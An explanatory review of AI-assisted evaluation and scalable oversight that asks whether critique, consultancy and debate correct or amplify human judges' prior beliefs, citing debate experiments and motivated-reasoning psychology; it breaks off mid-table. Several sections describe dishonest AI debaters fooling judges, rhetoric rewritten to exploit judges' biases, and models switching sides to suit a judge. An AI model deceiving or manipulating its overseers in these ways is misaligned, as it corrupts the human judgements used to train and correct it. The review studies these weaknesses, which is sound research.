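# Do AI-assisted evaluation schemes correct or amplify evaluators' prior beliefs?

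## How AI helps people evaluate, and how to tell correction from amplification

In AI-assisted evaluation, an AI system helps a person judge an AI system's work. The person might check whether a chatbot's answer is true, choose the better of two replies, or look for signs that a program does something its owner would not want. The help might be a suggested verdict, a list of flaws, or a debate between two models. Companies and researchers use it because AI systems now produce work too long or too specialised for most people to check alone.

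Evaluators already have opinions, and on some subjects strong ones. An AI can move them toward the truth, make them surer of what they believed before, or replace their opinions with its own.

The difference between correction and amplification matters because people's judgements are used to train and oversee AI systems. AI companies train their models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people choose between a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the kind they chose. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, find human judgements at every stage of the process, from selecting data to auditing AI systems and supervising them at work. Methods that hand much of the scoring to another model still depend on people somewhere. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*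 that oversight "bottoms out in human judgement". Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if people cannot tell true answers from false ones, RLHF will teach models to sound truthful whether or not they are, and they give this as a reason for studying better ways to judge.

In this literature, a judge is whoever decides which answer is right or better. The judge is usually a person, but researchers often use a language model instead (an LLM judge) because it is cheaper and faster. How much help a judge needs depends on the task. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what a person can do. A person can demonstrate some tasks. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. On the hardest tasks, a person cannot even recognise a good result, because the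 behaviour is too complicated or the answer has a flaw too subtle to spot. Scalable oversight means methods that aim to let judges supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

### From a single suggestion to a debate

A judge might have to decide whether home-made cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones, an example from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). The simplest help is one model's answer, such as "true", perhaps with a reason and a confidence score, which the judge can accept or reject. Experimenters usually have the judge answer alone, see the advice, and then decide whether to revise. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), Raees and Papangelis found this two-step design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed.

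Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested ten forms of one fact-checking assistant, varying whether people saw search results, selected evidence, the model's reasoning, its verdict or its confidence. Showing only search results is weaker advice than showing a verdict, because people still have to work out the answer themselves and can't simply accept the model's.

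When judges have to sort hundreds of passages into categories, AI can help by suggesting labels for each passage. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested three ways of showing these suggestions: a line of tags under the text, the same line with a note that the tags came from AI, and an interface with the model's choices already highlighted. In all three, judges could accept or reject the labels but saw no argument for them.

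A critique is a set of AI-written comments that point out flaws in the work a judge is assessing. If a chatbot has written an essay on masks, the critique might note that the essay relies on a study of a different fabric. The judge can check that comment, which a bare verdict would not allow. But the AI chooses which flaws to mention, so a long, detailed critique may steer the judge even if every comment is accurate. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) raises this concern about AI critiques of scientific papers.

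In consultancy, the judge can also question the AI. This AI, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time, so a judge who always agrees is right only half the time. Michael and colleagues introduced the format as a worst case of RLHF, in which the judge faces a single expert who knows more than the judge does and has no commitment to the truth.

In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it prefers. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to a 2024 proposal by Roger, whose version also trained the consultant to persuade its evaluators. Later experiments, including that paper's own, have mostly left out this training, so their consultants are probably less persuasive than Roger intended. Open consultancy is the format closest to ordinary life. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that someone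 deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is already in something like a consultancy, and nobody has told the chatbot which side to take.

Irving and colleagues set up debate as a game in which two AI systems see a question, state opposing answers, and take turns arguing for them in short statements. A judge then reads the exchange and picks a winner. Because one side's win is the other's loss, each has a reason to expose the other's errors. In some later versions, both debaters write at the same time in each round, which removes the advantage of speaking second, and the judge can question either one.

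Some schemes are hybrids. In open debate, a variant from Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, one debater defends the answer the model would have given anyway and the other has to oppose it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a scheme between critique and debate, in which one model proposes an answer and a second criticises it without having to argue for a different one.

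### Three outcomes that accuracy cannot separate

A judge's prior belief is what they believed about the question, and how confidently, before any AI help. It is narrower than their general outlook, which can be a poor predictor of whether that belief is right. Rahman and colleagues recruited people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and people with sceptical ones, and the two groups were about equally accurate on the specific claims before they got any help.

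Correction happens when judges who start with the wrong answer move to the right one more often than judges who start with the right one move away from it. Amplification happens when the AI's help makes judges more confident in, or committed to, what they already believed, whether or not it is true. Deference happens when judges adopt the AI's answer whether or not it is true, so the outcome depends on the AI and not on their prior beliefs.

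(The vocabulary is a trap. Kenton and colleagues write about schemes that "amplify" the AI's incorrect answers, meaning that judges pass the errors on, and by the definitions above that is deference. Jain and colleagues prefer the name "amplified oversight" for scalable oversight, and there the word is about extending what people can judge.)

In a hypothetical example, a hundred judges each face a different question with two possible answers. Before any help, 50 are right and 50 are wrong.

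In scheme X, 45 of the judges who started with the right answer keep it, and 20 of those who started with a wrong answer switch to the right one. In scheme Y, no judge switches, and all of them become more confident. In scheme Z, every judge follows an AI that is right on 75% of the questions, and equally often for judges who started right and judges who started wrong.

| Hypothetical scheme | Right at the end | Of those who started wrong, share who end right | Of those who started right, share who end wrong | Outcome |
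|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 65% | 40% | 10% | Correction |
| Y | 50% | 0% | 0% | Amplification |
| Z | 75% | 75% | 25% | Deference |

Scheme Z has the highest final accuracy, but on the quarter of questions where the AI errs, every judge ends up wrong, including those who would have been right alone. If the goal is only to get mostly correct answers, 75% accuracy is better than 65%, but the AI would do just as well without the judges. If the judges are there to catch the AI's mistakes, they catch none, and with an AI that is right 40% of the time, their accuracy drops to 40%.

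Counting how many judges switch answers does not settle the question either. In scheme Z, three-quarters of the judges who started wrong end up right, and only a quarter of those who started right end up wrong, so the scheme also meets the definition of correction. Distinguishing correction from deference to a good adviser requires examining the cases where the adviser was wrong.

Accuracy can also be 50% when many judges change their minds. If every judge blindly follows a consultant who is right half the time, half of them change their minds, and accuracy is the same as in scheme Y, where no judge did.

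### What a study has to measure

A good study asks each judge for an answer and a confidence level, both before and after the help. Without the confidence figures, scheme Y appears to have had no effect. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collect both, with confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Recchia and colleagues ask for a probability, which is slightly different. A pure guess on a two-option question has a 50% chance of being right, so "0, not at all confident" cannot mean a zero chance of being right.

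The study then has to count switches from wrong to right and from right to wrong separately, each as a share of the judges who could have made that switch. If 90 judges start right and 10 start wrong, five switches each way leave accuracy unchanged, even though half of the wrong judges switched and only one in eighteen of the right ones did. Carro and colleagues arranged for roughly half their judges to start with a false general belief about the topic, partly so that they could see movement in both directions. Two popular statistics, how often people agree with the AI and how often they switch to its answer, can't replace these counts because, as Raees and Papangelis point out, neither takes account of whether the AI was right.

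That calls for splitting the results by the AI's correctness. Shi and colleagues write q₁ for the judges' accuracy on questions the AI gets right and q₀ for their accuracy on questions it gets wrong. Overall accuracy is the weighted average:

accuracy = P(AI right) × q₁ + P(AI wrong) × q₀

For scheme Z this is 0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 0% = 75%. Without help, q₁ and q₀ were both 50%. Help raised q₁ by 50 points and lowered q₀ by 50, and the total rose only because the AI is right more often than it is wrong. Milder versions of this occur in real data. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where the AI was also right on 75% of trials, some ways of presenting the advice got people to follow it more often without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

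Whether the AI initially agreed with the judge also matters. Research on reliance uses two measures for cases where they disagreed. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines the underlying outcomes in plain terms. Relative AI reliance is how often the judge switched when the judge started wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the judge held firm when the judge started right and the AI was wrong. Scheme Z scores 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance. Judges who never change their answers, as in scheme Y, score the reverse if the AI gave them any advice to ignore. A judge who could tell good advice from bad would score high on both.

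These measures are good at detecting deference, but they miss amplification almost completely. Raees and Papangelis set out all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer, and the relative-reliance approach leaves out the four in which the judge and the AI agreed from the start. Amplification is most likely to go unnoticed in those cases, because when the AI backs a wrong belief and the judge keeps it, only the judge's confidence changes. An older scoring method counts that judge as over-relying on the AI, which also seems wrong, since the judge might have given the same answer alone.

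It is useful to split results into four groups, by whether the AI was right and whether it agreed with the judge, and to record confidence in each. Rahman and colleagues report their consultancy accuracy this way. When the AI is right and the judge is wrong, a judge who weighs the argument and a judge who simply obeys will both switch. The two behave differently when the AI is wrong and the judge is right. In debate, the two AIs argue for opposite answers, so there is no single piece of advice to agree with. The experimenter therefore needs to know which answer the model would have given by itself, which open debate includes by design.

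Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, needs its own score, usually the Brier score. This is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the judge gave to the correct answer, averaged over all judgements. Lower is better. A judge who is always certain and right scores 0, one who always says 50% scores 0.25, and one who is always certain and wrong scores 1. If the judges in scheme Y go from 70% to 90% sure of their answers while their accuracy stays at 50%, their Brier score worsens from 0.29 to 0.41.

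The Brier score can also mislead. If 90 of the 100 judges had started right, the same rise in confidence would have improved the score from 0.13 to 0.09, even though the help affected them in the same way. And if everyone is equally confident, the Brier score ranks scheme Z above scheme X, just as accuracy does. It should therefore be used alongside the switches and the splits, not in place of them.

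Last, there should be a control group that gets no AI help, because people who answer a question twice may improve simply by thinking about it for longer. Kenton and colleagues include a condition in which the judge answers directly, and Jain and colleagues have unassisted raters. Carro and colleagues instead compare against the judges' own first answers. This accounts for what the judges already knew but not for the effect of a second look alone, though their consultancy condition partly addresses that effect. Asking for a first answer is itself an intervention, and Jain and colleagues cite evidence that people rely on AI less blindly when they have to commit to an answer before seeing its advice. Ideally, some judges in the control group would answer twice and others only once.

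An experiment can show whether debate corrects or amplifies prior beliefs only if the judges have some. Michael and colleagues built their debates around science fiction stories that the judges had not read, and in 91% of the debates the judges began with credences between 45% and 55%. Using unfamiliar stories was sensible for their purpose, since it stopped judges from relying on what they knew. But it means we can learn almost nothing from this well-known experiment about how debate affects people with strong prior beliefs.

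More fundamentally, *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) argues that judge accuracy is the wrong target for alignment, and that researchers should measure how much a scheme rewards an AI for telling the truth over deceiving. That may well be right for training, but it does not replace the measurements above, which show how a scheme affects the evaluator.

### Contested facts and contested values

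Almost everything so far assumes that evaluators' judgments can be checked against a correct answer. *Cognitive Science*, the research agenda on human supervision from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explicitly assumes that someone could in principle know the quality of an AI's outputs, even if it is hard to see at the time.

The assumption holds for contested facts, because there is an answer that researchers can score judges against. Rahman and colleagues used COVID-19 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. Whether cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones is a question of this sort, but whether a mask mandate is worth the burden it puts on people is a contested value question. The filtration figures are relevant to it, but two people can accept them and still disagree. Real arguments often mix the two kinds of question. If a study does too, its results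 can't show whether a judge has learned a fact or taken on someone else's priorities.

The distinction is not always clear, because some factual questions have an answer in principle but no usable answer key in practice. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI system is dangerous. Oversight schemes generally assume that one person can judge each small question correctly, but human experts may disagree on questions like this.

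On value questions, researchers can still identify deference and amplification, but correction is harder to establish because it requires a right answer. They can detect deference without an answer key by randomizing which side the AI recommends and checking whether judges follow. Amplification still shows up in the confidence figures, but it is less obviously a fault. Someone who hears a good argument for a view they already hold, and becomes more confident in it, has not necessarily made a mistake.

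One possible substitute is the majority view. For text-labeling tasks with several plausible answers, Schroeder and colleagues used as their standard any label that at least three of five unassisted people chose. This is practical, but it measures agreement with other people, and a minority view on a moral question is not an error in the way a wrong date is. The method also fails badly if the people who set the standard have seen the AI's suggestions, because the standard then shifts toward the AI's answers and makes the AI appear more accurate than it is.

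A better standard, at least in principle, is the judge's own considered judgement, meaning the view they would hold after taking their time, with the relevant facts in front of them and the best objections answered. Help corrects a judge if it brings their answer closer to that view. The judge's reasons need to be recorded along with the answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), on personal and moral advice, distinguishes agreement with an adviser's decision from agreement with the values behind it, and cites evidence that people who like an AI's conclusion scrutinise its reasoning less.

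Considered judgement is hard to measure because the AI may change it too. Researchers can ask people again some weeks later, without the AI, whether they stand by their answers. But someone a chatbot has talked into a new view of assisted dying may still sincerely endorse it a month later. The fair comparison is therefore with people who spent just as long thinking about the question but never spoke to the chatbot.

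## The view that opposing arguments correct a judge's beliefs

The case for debate starts from the fact that people can often check an answer they could never have worked out. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the board game Go. If a program far stronger than any human proposes a move, a beginner can't tell whether the move is good. But a second copy of the program can reply with its best countermove, the first copy can reply to that, and so on until the game ends and the beginner counts the score. The result is decent evidence about the proposed move, even though the beginner understood almost none of the moves that followed.

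Irving and colleagues want debate to do the same for questions in ordinary language. Their central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A debater who lies faces an opponent who gains by exposing the lie. If the claim is true, that opponent also has the easier job, so honesty is the best way to win. In the original version, the two AIs choose their own answers and may give the same one. The researchers hope that well-trained debaters would both give the true answer, because any other answer would lose.

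### How a debate narrows to one checkable point

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) describe a short debate about a photograph that the judge cannot see. The photograph shows a puppy, but one debater argues that it shows a cat, while the other tells the truth. Both can draw rectangles on the photograph, and the judge sees these rectangles on a blank background. At the end, each debater may reveal one pixel.

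The honest debater marks a rectangle and says that it contains a long, floppy ear. The liar marks part of the same ear and calls it the pointed ear of a cat. The lie is plausible because that patch does look like a pointed ear. The honest debater replies that a pointed ear at that angle would have part of a head next to it, and there is only brick. The liar says the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. The honest debater answers that there would then be an edge where the bricks cover the head, and marks the place where it should be, but the whole rectangle is one colour. The next step would be to reveal a pixel there, and the liar resigns.

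Each time the dishonest debater revised its story, the story became more specific, until it included a claim that could be disproved by checking a single pixel. The honest debater only had to describe what was in the picture, and the judge never had to form an opinion about the picture as a whole.

The same method works in arithmetic. Suppose an AI misstates how many prime numbers there are below a billion, a count no person could check by hand, and then gives a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. The AI then splits that half in the same way, and after about thirty splits the two sides are arguing about whether one particular number is prime. The judge only has to check that the counts add up at each split and that the last number is or isn't prime, which is easy.

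Irving and colleagues describe this using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. A judge who can only do a quick check of a proposed answer can settle problems in the class NP, accepting if some answer x passes the check. With an opponent, the judge accepts if some x passes the check for every objection y. With more rounds of answer and objection, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a large class that includes perfect play in turn-limited Go. This assumes perfect debaters and a judge who never makes a mistake on the small final check, and Irving and colleagues call it only an analogy.

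Debates can stay short because the two sides follow a single line of argument. In another example, the question is where to go on holiday. One AI says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Neither mentions the beaches, but if both debaters are good, the loser would have raised them had that been the better line. The path they took is therefore evidence about all the paths they did not take. The debate ends when one side has nothing left that could change the judge's mind, even if the judge felt sure earlier. A judge who felt sure after the passport objection and stopped there would have missed the reply about the expedited service.

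Debate works less well for questions that depend on combining a lot of weak evidence. If ten studies all used the same data, a debater might successfully defend each one while the judge still has no idea how much evidence they provide together. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* says that debate and similar schemes have no good way to combine correlated evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that one side could summarize the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary, but they are not sure that this gives the right result in general.

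### When the judge already believes the lie

Irving and colleagues themselves ask whether, if one AI opens with a false statement that the judge already believes, the other AI can change the judge's mind. Their concern is partly about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. The format adds another difficulty, because the rebuttal may rely on a premise that both AIs accept and the judge does not.

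Suppose a judge is convinced that cloth masks filter as well as surgical ones and thinks laboratories fake results that show otherwise. The honest AI cites a laboratory test. Its opponent knows the test was sound and looks for a weakness elsewhere, so the two never argue about the test, and the judge dismisses it. A good debater would notice this and defend the test, but that would use up turns in the debate, and the judge may distrust the next source too.

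Irving and colleagues propose several remedies, including a majority vote among randomly chosen judges. Condorcet's jury theorem, which Irving and Askell cite, shows that this can help or hurt. If eleven judges vote independently, the majority is right about 75% of the time when each judge is right 60% of the time, but only about 25% of the time when each is right 40% of the time. So voting helps when judges make different mistakes, but makes things worse when most of them share the same false belief.

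Choosing better judges looks more promising for shared errors. Irving and colleagues cite a 1997 study in which Stanovich and West partly predicted people's belief bias from their cognitive ability and open-mindedness. Training and practice might also help, as might the wording of the instructions, since people score better on science tests when told to answer from what is known rather than what they believe. The last remedy is to identify the questions people judge badly and not trust debate on those. This is sensible, but it rules out debate on some of the questions where people most need help.

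Skilled debaters would also learn to influence the judge's bias directly. Irving and colleagues expect this to help if belief bias is easier to reduce than to increase, and to do harm otherwise. They don't claim to know which is easier.

Irving and Askell suggest that debate has a threshold. A judge who is biased but willing to adjust when someone points out the bias will end up less biased, while a judge who readily accepts any evidence for a favourite view will reward debaters for supplying it. (They call debate an "amplifier" in both cases, so their use of the word includes correction.) They describe the threshold as only an intuition, and say that nobody knows which side of it most people are on, or whether it is in the same place for every question. They use this uncertainty to argue for experiments.

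People could play both debaters and the judge, so this could be tested in 2019, before AI could debate. Irving and Askell hoped for research like that on superforecasters, amateurs who predict world events better than many professionals and whose methods others can partly learn. They also tried a few debates on theoretical computer science with lay judges. In one, even the layperson who had been present throughout picked the liar, because of a misunderstanding about the question that the honest debater never noticed. After that, they let a judge ask questions during the debate.

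Their list of criteria for a good experiment influenced which experiments researchers ran. It requires that the false answer be plausible and that the judge not know the right answer in advance. The list also includes testing a known bias, but as optional. The easiest way to meet the requirements is to ask people about something they have never heard of, and researchers largely did that.

### What the mathematics implies about a wrong prior

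Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a simple mathematical model of debate. The world is a long list of features, and the question is about a quantity that depends on them. In each round, each debater reveals the true value of one feature. The judge starts with the correct probability for each possible world and updates perfectly on what is revealed. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

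In this model, the judge reaches the right answer if it depends on no more features than there are rounds, because the honest debater can reveal them all. With even one more feature, the result can be as wrong as possible. For example, if a claim is true only when eleven separate conditions hold and the debate has ten rounds, the honest debater can show only ten of them, and the opponent can keep the eleventh from the judge by not mentioning it.

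A wrong prior does no lasting damage when the honest side can reveal everything relevant, since nothing is left to guess. It does matter when each argument only makes the answer more or less probable. For independent pieces of evidence, Kovařík and Carey write the judge's belief in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false), and the arguments simply add up:

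final log-odds = starting log-odds + evidence for − evidence against

If the starting term is wrong, the final figure is wrong by the same amount, however long the debate lasts, though strong evidence can outweigh the error. The table applies the formula to three hypothetical judges, for debates in which the evidence on balance favours the truth by 3 to 1 and by 20 to 1.

| Judge's initial belief in the true answer | After evidence of 3 to 1 | After evidence of 20 to 1 |
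|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 10% | 25% | 69% |
| 1% | 3% | 17% |

A debate that makes an undecided judge 95% sure of the truth still leaves a strongly mistaken judge strongly mistaken. The mistaken judge is not reasoning badly, since both judges apply the same rule to the same evidence.

This model of a biased judge is also optimistic, since real people may discount evidence against their side as well as start with wrong beliefs. Kovařík and Carey define a judge with a wrong prior but leave the analysis for future work. They add in a footnote that the failures they found in worst-case worlds might become the norm with a biased judge.

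### Early experiments with undecided judges

Michael and colleagues reported the first encouraging results. The debates were about science fiction stories the judges had not read, and debaters could quote short passages to them. Most of the 19 participants were students on New York University's debate team, and they took turns as debaters and judges. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 argued instead of humans, judges were right about as often in debates (78%) as in consultancies (80%), apparently because the model was bad at using evidence and at lying.

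Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Their human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. In a separate test with AI judges, they made the debaters more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model, also without the story, rated most convincing. The debaters improved more at defending true answers than false ones, so the judges became more accurate. With a single consultant, more persuasion made the judges less accurate. This is the best evidence for the central claim, because it suggests that the advantage of defending the true answer grows as debaters get better.

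We learn little from either experiment about people who start out with false beliefs, because judges have hardly any stake in the answer to a question about a story they haven't read. Michael and colleagues come closest to testing existing views in their analysis of errors. In 29% of the debates that judges got wrong (about seven cases), the dishonest debater had appealed to the judge's false intuition.

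A program also helped judges find the truth by marking which quotations really came from the story, so they could rely on those. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without it, a debater could invent an alternative plot and the judge would never find out. Most contested questions have no such program, and the disagreement is often about whether to trust the source.

### Does the truth have an advantage?

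Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested the premise more directly in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, chosen because readers of the story had often suspected that character. Each of the 369 participants read one debate without reading the story, and earned a bonus for naming the culprit. In most debates, a model had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. The researchers used four kinds of manipulation, which changed how a side presented and argued its case, and applied each to both true and false accusations.

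Manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). It helped whichever side used it, so winning depended less on being right. Only 30% of participants could identify which side's argument was biased, and those who could were less likely to vote for that side.

None of the four kinds of manipulation had a significant effect by itself, although the estimates were similar, from 7 to 11 points. One kind also gave the manipulated side an extra supporting reason, so some of its effect may be due to content. Liu and colleagues had also screened the debates in advance, keeping a manipulated version only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and changed none in the opposite direction. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of manipulation selected because it swayed AI judges, not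 the effect of an average rhetorical trick.

The difference by speaking order was larger. Participants were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If the two groups were about equal in size, overall accuracy was around 52%, close to chance. But each story kept the same order throughout, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories, and the second pair may have been harder. The first speaker won most of the time in both pairs (63% and 59%), which suggests that order matters, though four stories are too few to say how much.

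Kovařík and Carey suggest as a rule of thumb that if reversing the speaking order makes a big difference, the debate is probably not tracking the truth well. In their model the last speaker benefits because nobody can answer the final argument, though they allow that first impressions could favour whoever opens. Irving and colleagues anticipated the problem and suggested that both sides write at the same time, or that the judge see two debates with the order reversed. These fixes are easy to apply, so the order effect seems to me the lesser worry for debate's defenders.

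The premise may also fail because nobody argues against the judge's false belief. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, asked four language models for their positions on 145 moral and other subjective questions, keeping only questions on which every model answered consistently. They then told each model that it would have to persuade a judge, described the judge as someone likely to disagree with it, and let it choose a side. For example, a model that put duty above retribution might face a vindictive judge who favored vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side that would suit the judge, but they rarely switched when they were given no description of the judge.

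The original proposal lets both debaters choose their answers. If both choose what the judge already believes, the judge hears two experts agree instead of a debate. Irving and colleagues would reply that either debater could then win by arguing for the truth. That is correct if the judge can be persuaded, which is the question in dispute. Carro and colleagues avoided the problem by assigning the second model the opposite side, which an experimenter can always do.

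More favourably for debate, the models in the same experiment won more often when they argued for what they had said they believed. But the questions had no right answers, so this shows an advantage for sincerity, not truth. An AI system that sincerely held a false belief would have the same advantage. The judge was also a language model, and it tended to favour the same position on a given question whichever debater argued for it. Carro and colleagues suspect that its prior beliefs strongly influenced its verdicts.

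Defenders of debate can fairly object that the experiment with detective stories gave the opponent no chance to respond to the manipulation. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent never pointed out that a rewritten speech was padded or illogical. Irving and colleagues want judges to punish misleading statements after the other side has exposed them. The experiment shows that people can be manipulated while reading a debate, but not that the manipulation would survive a competent reply. Liu and colleagues have not given up on debate, and suggest checklists that make judges assess the evidence and the logic before they decide.

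The reply is weaker for false beliefs that many people share. Hilton and Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, accept that a debate scheme must not only average out people's random mistakes but also be safe when people consistently err in the same direction. They note that both the UK AI Security Institute's own safety argument for debate and Anthropic's research agenda identify this as a weak point, and they offer changes that would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. Better debaters may not help, since a debater skilled enough to find the best rebuttal can also find the judge's blind spot. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* similarly argues that, with AI research agents, optimisation leaves mainly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

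### What the view predicts for judges who start wrong

If opposing arguments correct beliefs, judges who start with a wrong answer should switch more often than judges who start with the right one. They should also do better in debate than in consultancy, because an opposing debater can raise the objection that a dishonest consultant leaves out. Carro and colleagues are among those who have since sorted judges by prior belief to test this, in a 2026 experiment.

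The judge's initial confidence should matter too. A judge who leans slightly toward the wrong answer should change sides easily, while one who is 99% sure may not change sides at all. More rounds and more skilled debaters should help in both cases, but even a long debate may not correct a judge who rejects the sources that the debaters take for granted.

Researchers can sometimes partly test whether debate corrects bias, even on value questions. Irving and Askell suggest using an experiment in which employers responded differently to otherwise identical résumés depending on whether the name sounded white or African American. Nobody knows which applicants deserved an interview, but most people agree that the name should not decide who gets one. If debate corrects this kind of bias, the name should affect judges' decisions less after a few rounds of argument than before.

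Kovařík and Carey's formula predicts that evidence favouring the truth moves every judge toward it, whatever they believed at the start, including judges who don't change their verdict. A judge who was 90% sure of the wrong answer might end up 75% sure of it. An experimenter who records only verdicts would count this as a failure, even though the judge has moved closer to the truth. Under the formula, a judge who hears a stronger case for the truth than for the falsehood cannot become more certain of the falsehood.

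## The view that people use new arguments to confirm what they believe

Kovařík and Carey's formula gives an argument the same weight whoever hears it. Many psychologists think instead that people's existing beliefs affect how strong an argument looks to them, so a supporter and an opponent can read the same text and each find more reason to keep their view. If these psychologists are right, a debate between two AI systems could give a judge with a mistaken belief new reasons to hold it.

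### Two studies of the death penalty

The best-known evidence comes from Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and picked 48 with firm views. Half supported it and thought it deterred murder, and half opposed it and doubted that it did. Each of the 48 then read about two invented studies with opposite findings on whether the death penalty deters murder. One study compared states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so neither side always had the better design.

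Both groups of students read about the same two studies. They first saw a card with only the result, then a fuller account with the method, some criticisms and the authors' replies. On a scale from −8 to 8 for how convincing each study was, supporters gave the pro-deterrence study 1.4 and the other study −1.8. Opponents gave them −2.1 and 0.1. Lord and colleagues called this tendency to judge evidence more favourably when it agrees with one's views biased assimilation. At the end, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it.

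In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), Guess and Coppock point out another result in the original tables. When the students had seen only the bare findings, both groups moved the way each finding pointed. Supporters who read that the death penalty had failed to deter murder shifted 0.7 points against it. Once they had read the method, the criticisms and the replies, the same study left them 0.7 points more in favour than before. The natural explanation is that the extra detail gave them something to argue with, and an AI critique consists mostly of extra detail. But the contrast may be a fluke, because the groups were small and, when Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure, unwelcome findings did not shift either group's attitude even before participants read the details.

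### Why people weigh arguments unevenly

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, explained results like these by people's goals. People who want an accurate answer use the methods of reasoning they think best, while people who want a particular answer use whichever methods seem likely to produce it, which affects what they try to remember and how they test a claim. Kunda added that people can't believe whatever they like, because they have to be able to construct a justification that seems reasonable. A judge who wants cloth masks to work needs a reason to dismiss the laboratory test, such as a small sample. AI assistance could loosen this limit, since a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any position in seconds.

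In two experiments described in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and then judged them weaker. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, found the same pattern with arguments about affirmative action and gun control. Their participants argued against the arguments they disagreed with and accepted those they agreed with without much checking. Taber and Lodge also reported that attitudes hardened, most of all among people with the strongest views and the most political knowledge.

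It is sensible to check a surprising claim carefully, but checking only one side's claims biases the judgment. Suppose a judge reads twelve arguments for each of two answers, and four of the arguments on each side are flawed. If the judge looks for flaws only in the arguments for the answer they disbelieve, they will count twelve sound arguments for the answer they favor and eight for the other, even though every objection they raised was correct.

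Skill with numbers may not stop people from reading new evidence as support for what they already believe. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013) gave people a small table of results that is easy to misread. Such a table might show, for example, that 200 of 300 treated patients recovered, and 90 of 100 untreated ones. The treated group has more recoveries but a lower recovery rate, 67% against 90%, so the treatment looks harmful. When the study's table was about a skin-rash treatment, numerate people did much better than others. When the same table was about a gun-control ban, answers were less accurate and split along political lines, more widely among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people used their skill selectively, to reach the reading that fitted their politics.

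### How more evidence can strengthen a wrong belief

*First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) presents a model of this bias that is simple enough to work through by hand. A person chooses between two answers using a series of independent signals. Each signal points to the right answer with probability θ > ½. The person updates by Bayes' rule, like the judge in Kovařík and Carey's model, but when a signal contradicts the answer they currently favour, they misread it as support with probability q. They never misread a signal that supports their favoured answer, and they don't know that they misread any.

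Suppose θ is 0.6 and the person leans toward the wrong answer. Then 60% of the signals contradict them, but they recognise only some of these:

share of signals perceived as contrary = 0.6 × (1 − q)

Their belief drifts toward the truth if this share is above one half, and away from it if the share is below one half. The share equals one half when q = 1/6, or, for other values of θ, when q = 1 − 1/(2θ). The table shows how a person who leans the wrong way interprets 100 signals, on average, while the lean lasts.

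| Chance of misreading a contrary signal (q) | Perceived as contrary | Perceived as supportive | Net movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 20 toward the truth |
| 0.1 | 54 | 46 | 8 toward the truth |
| 1/6 | 50 | 50 | none |
| 0.3 | 42 | 58 | 16 away from the truth |

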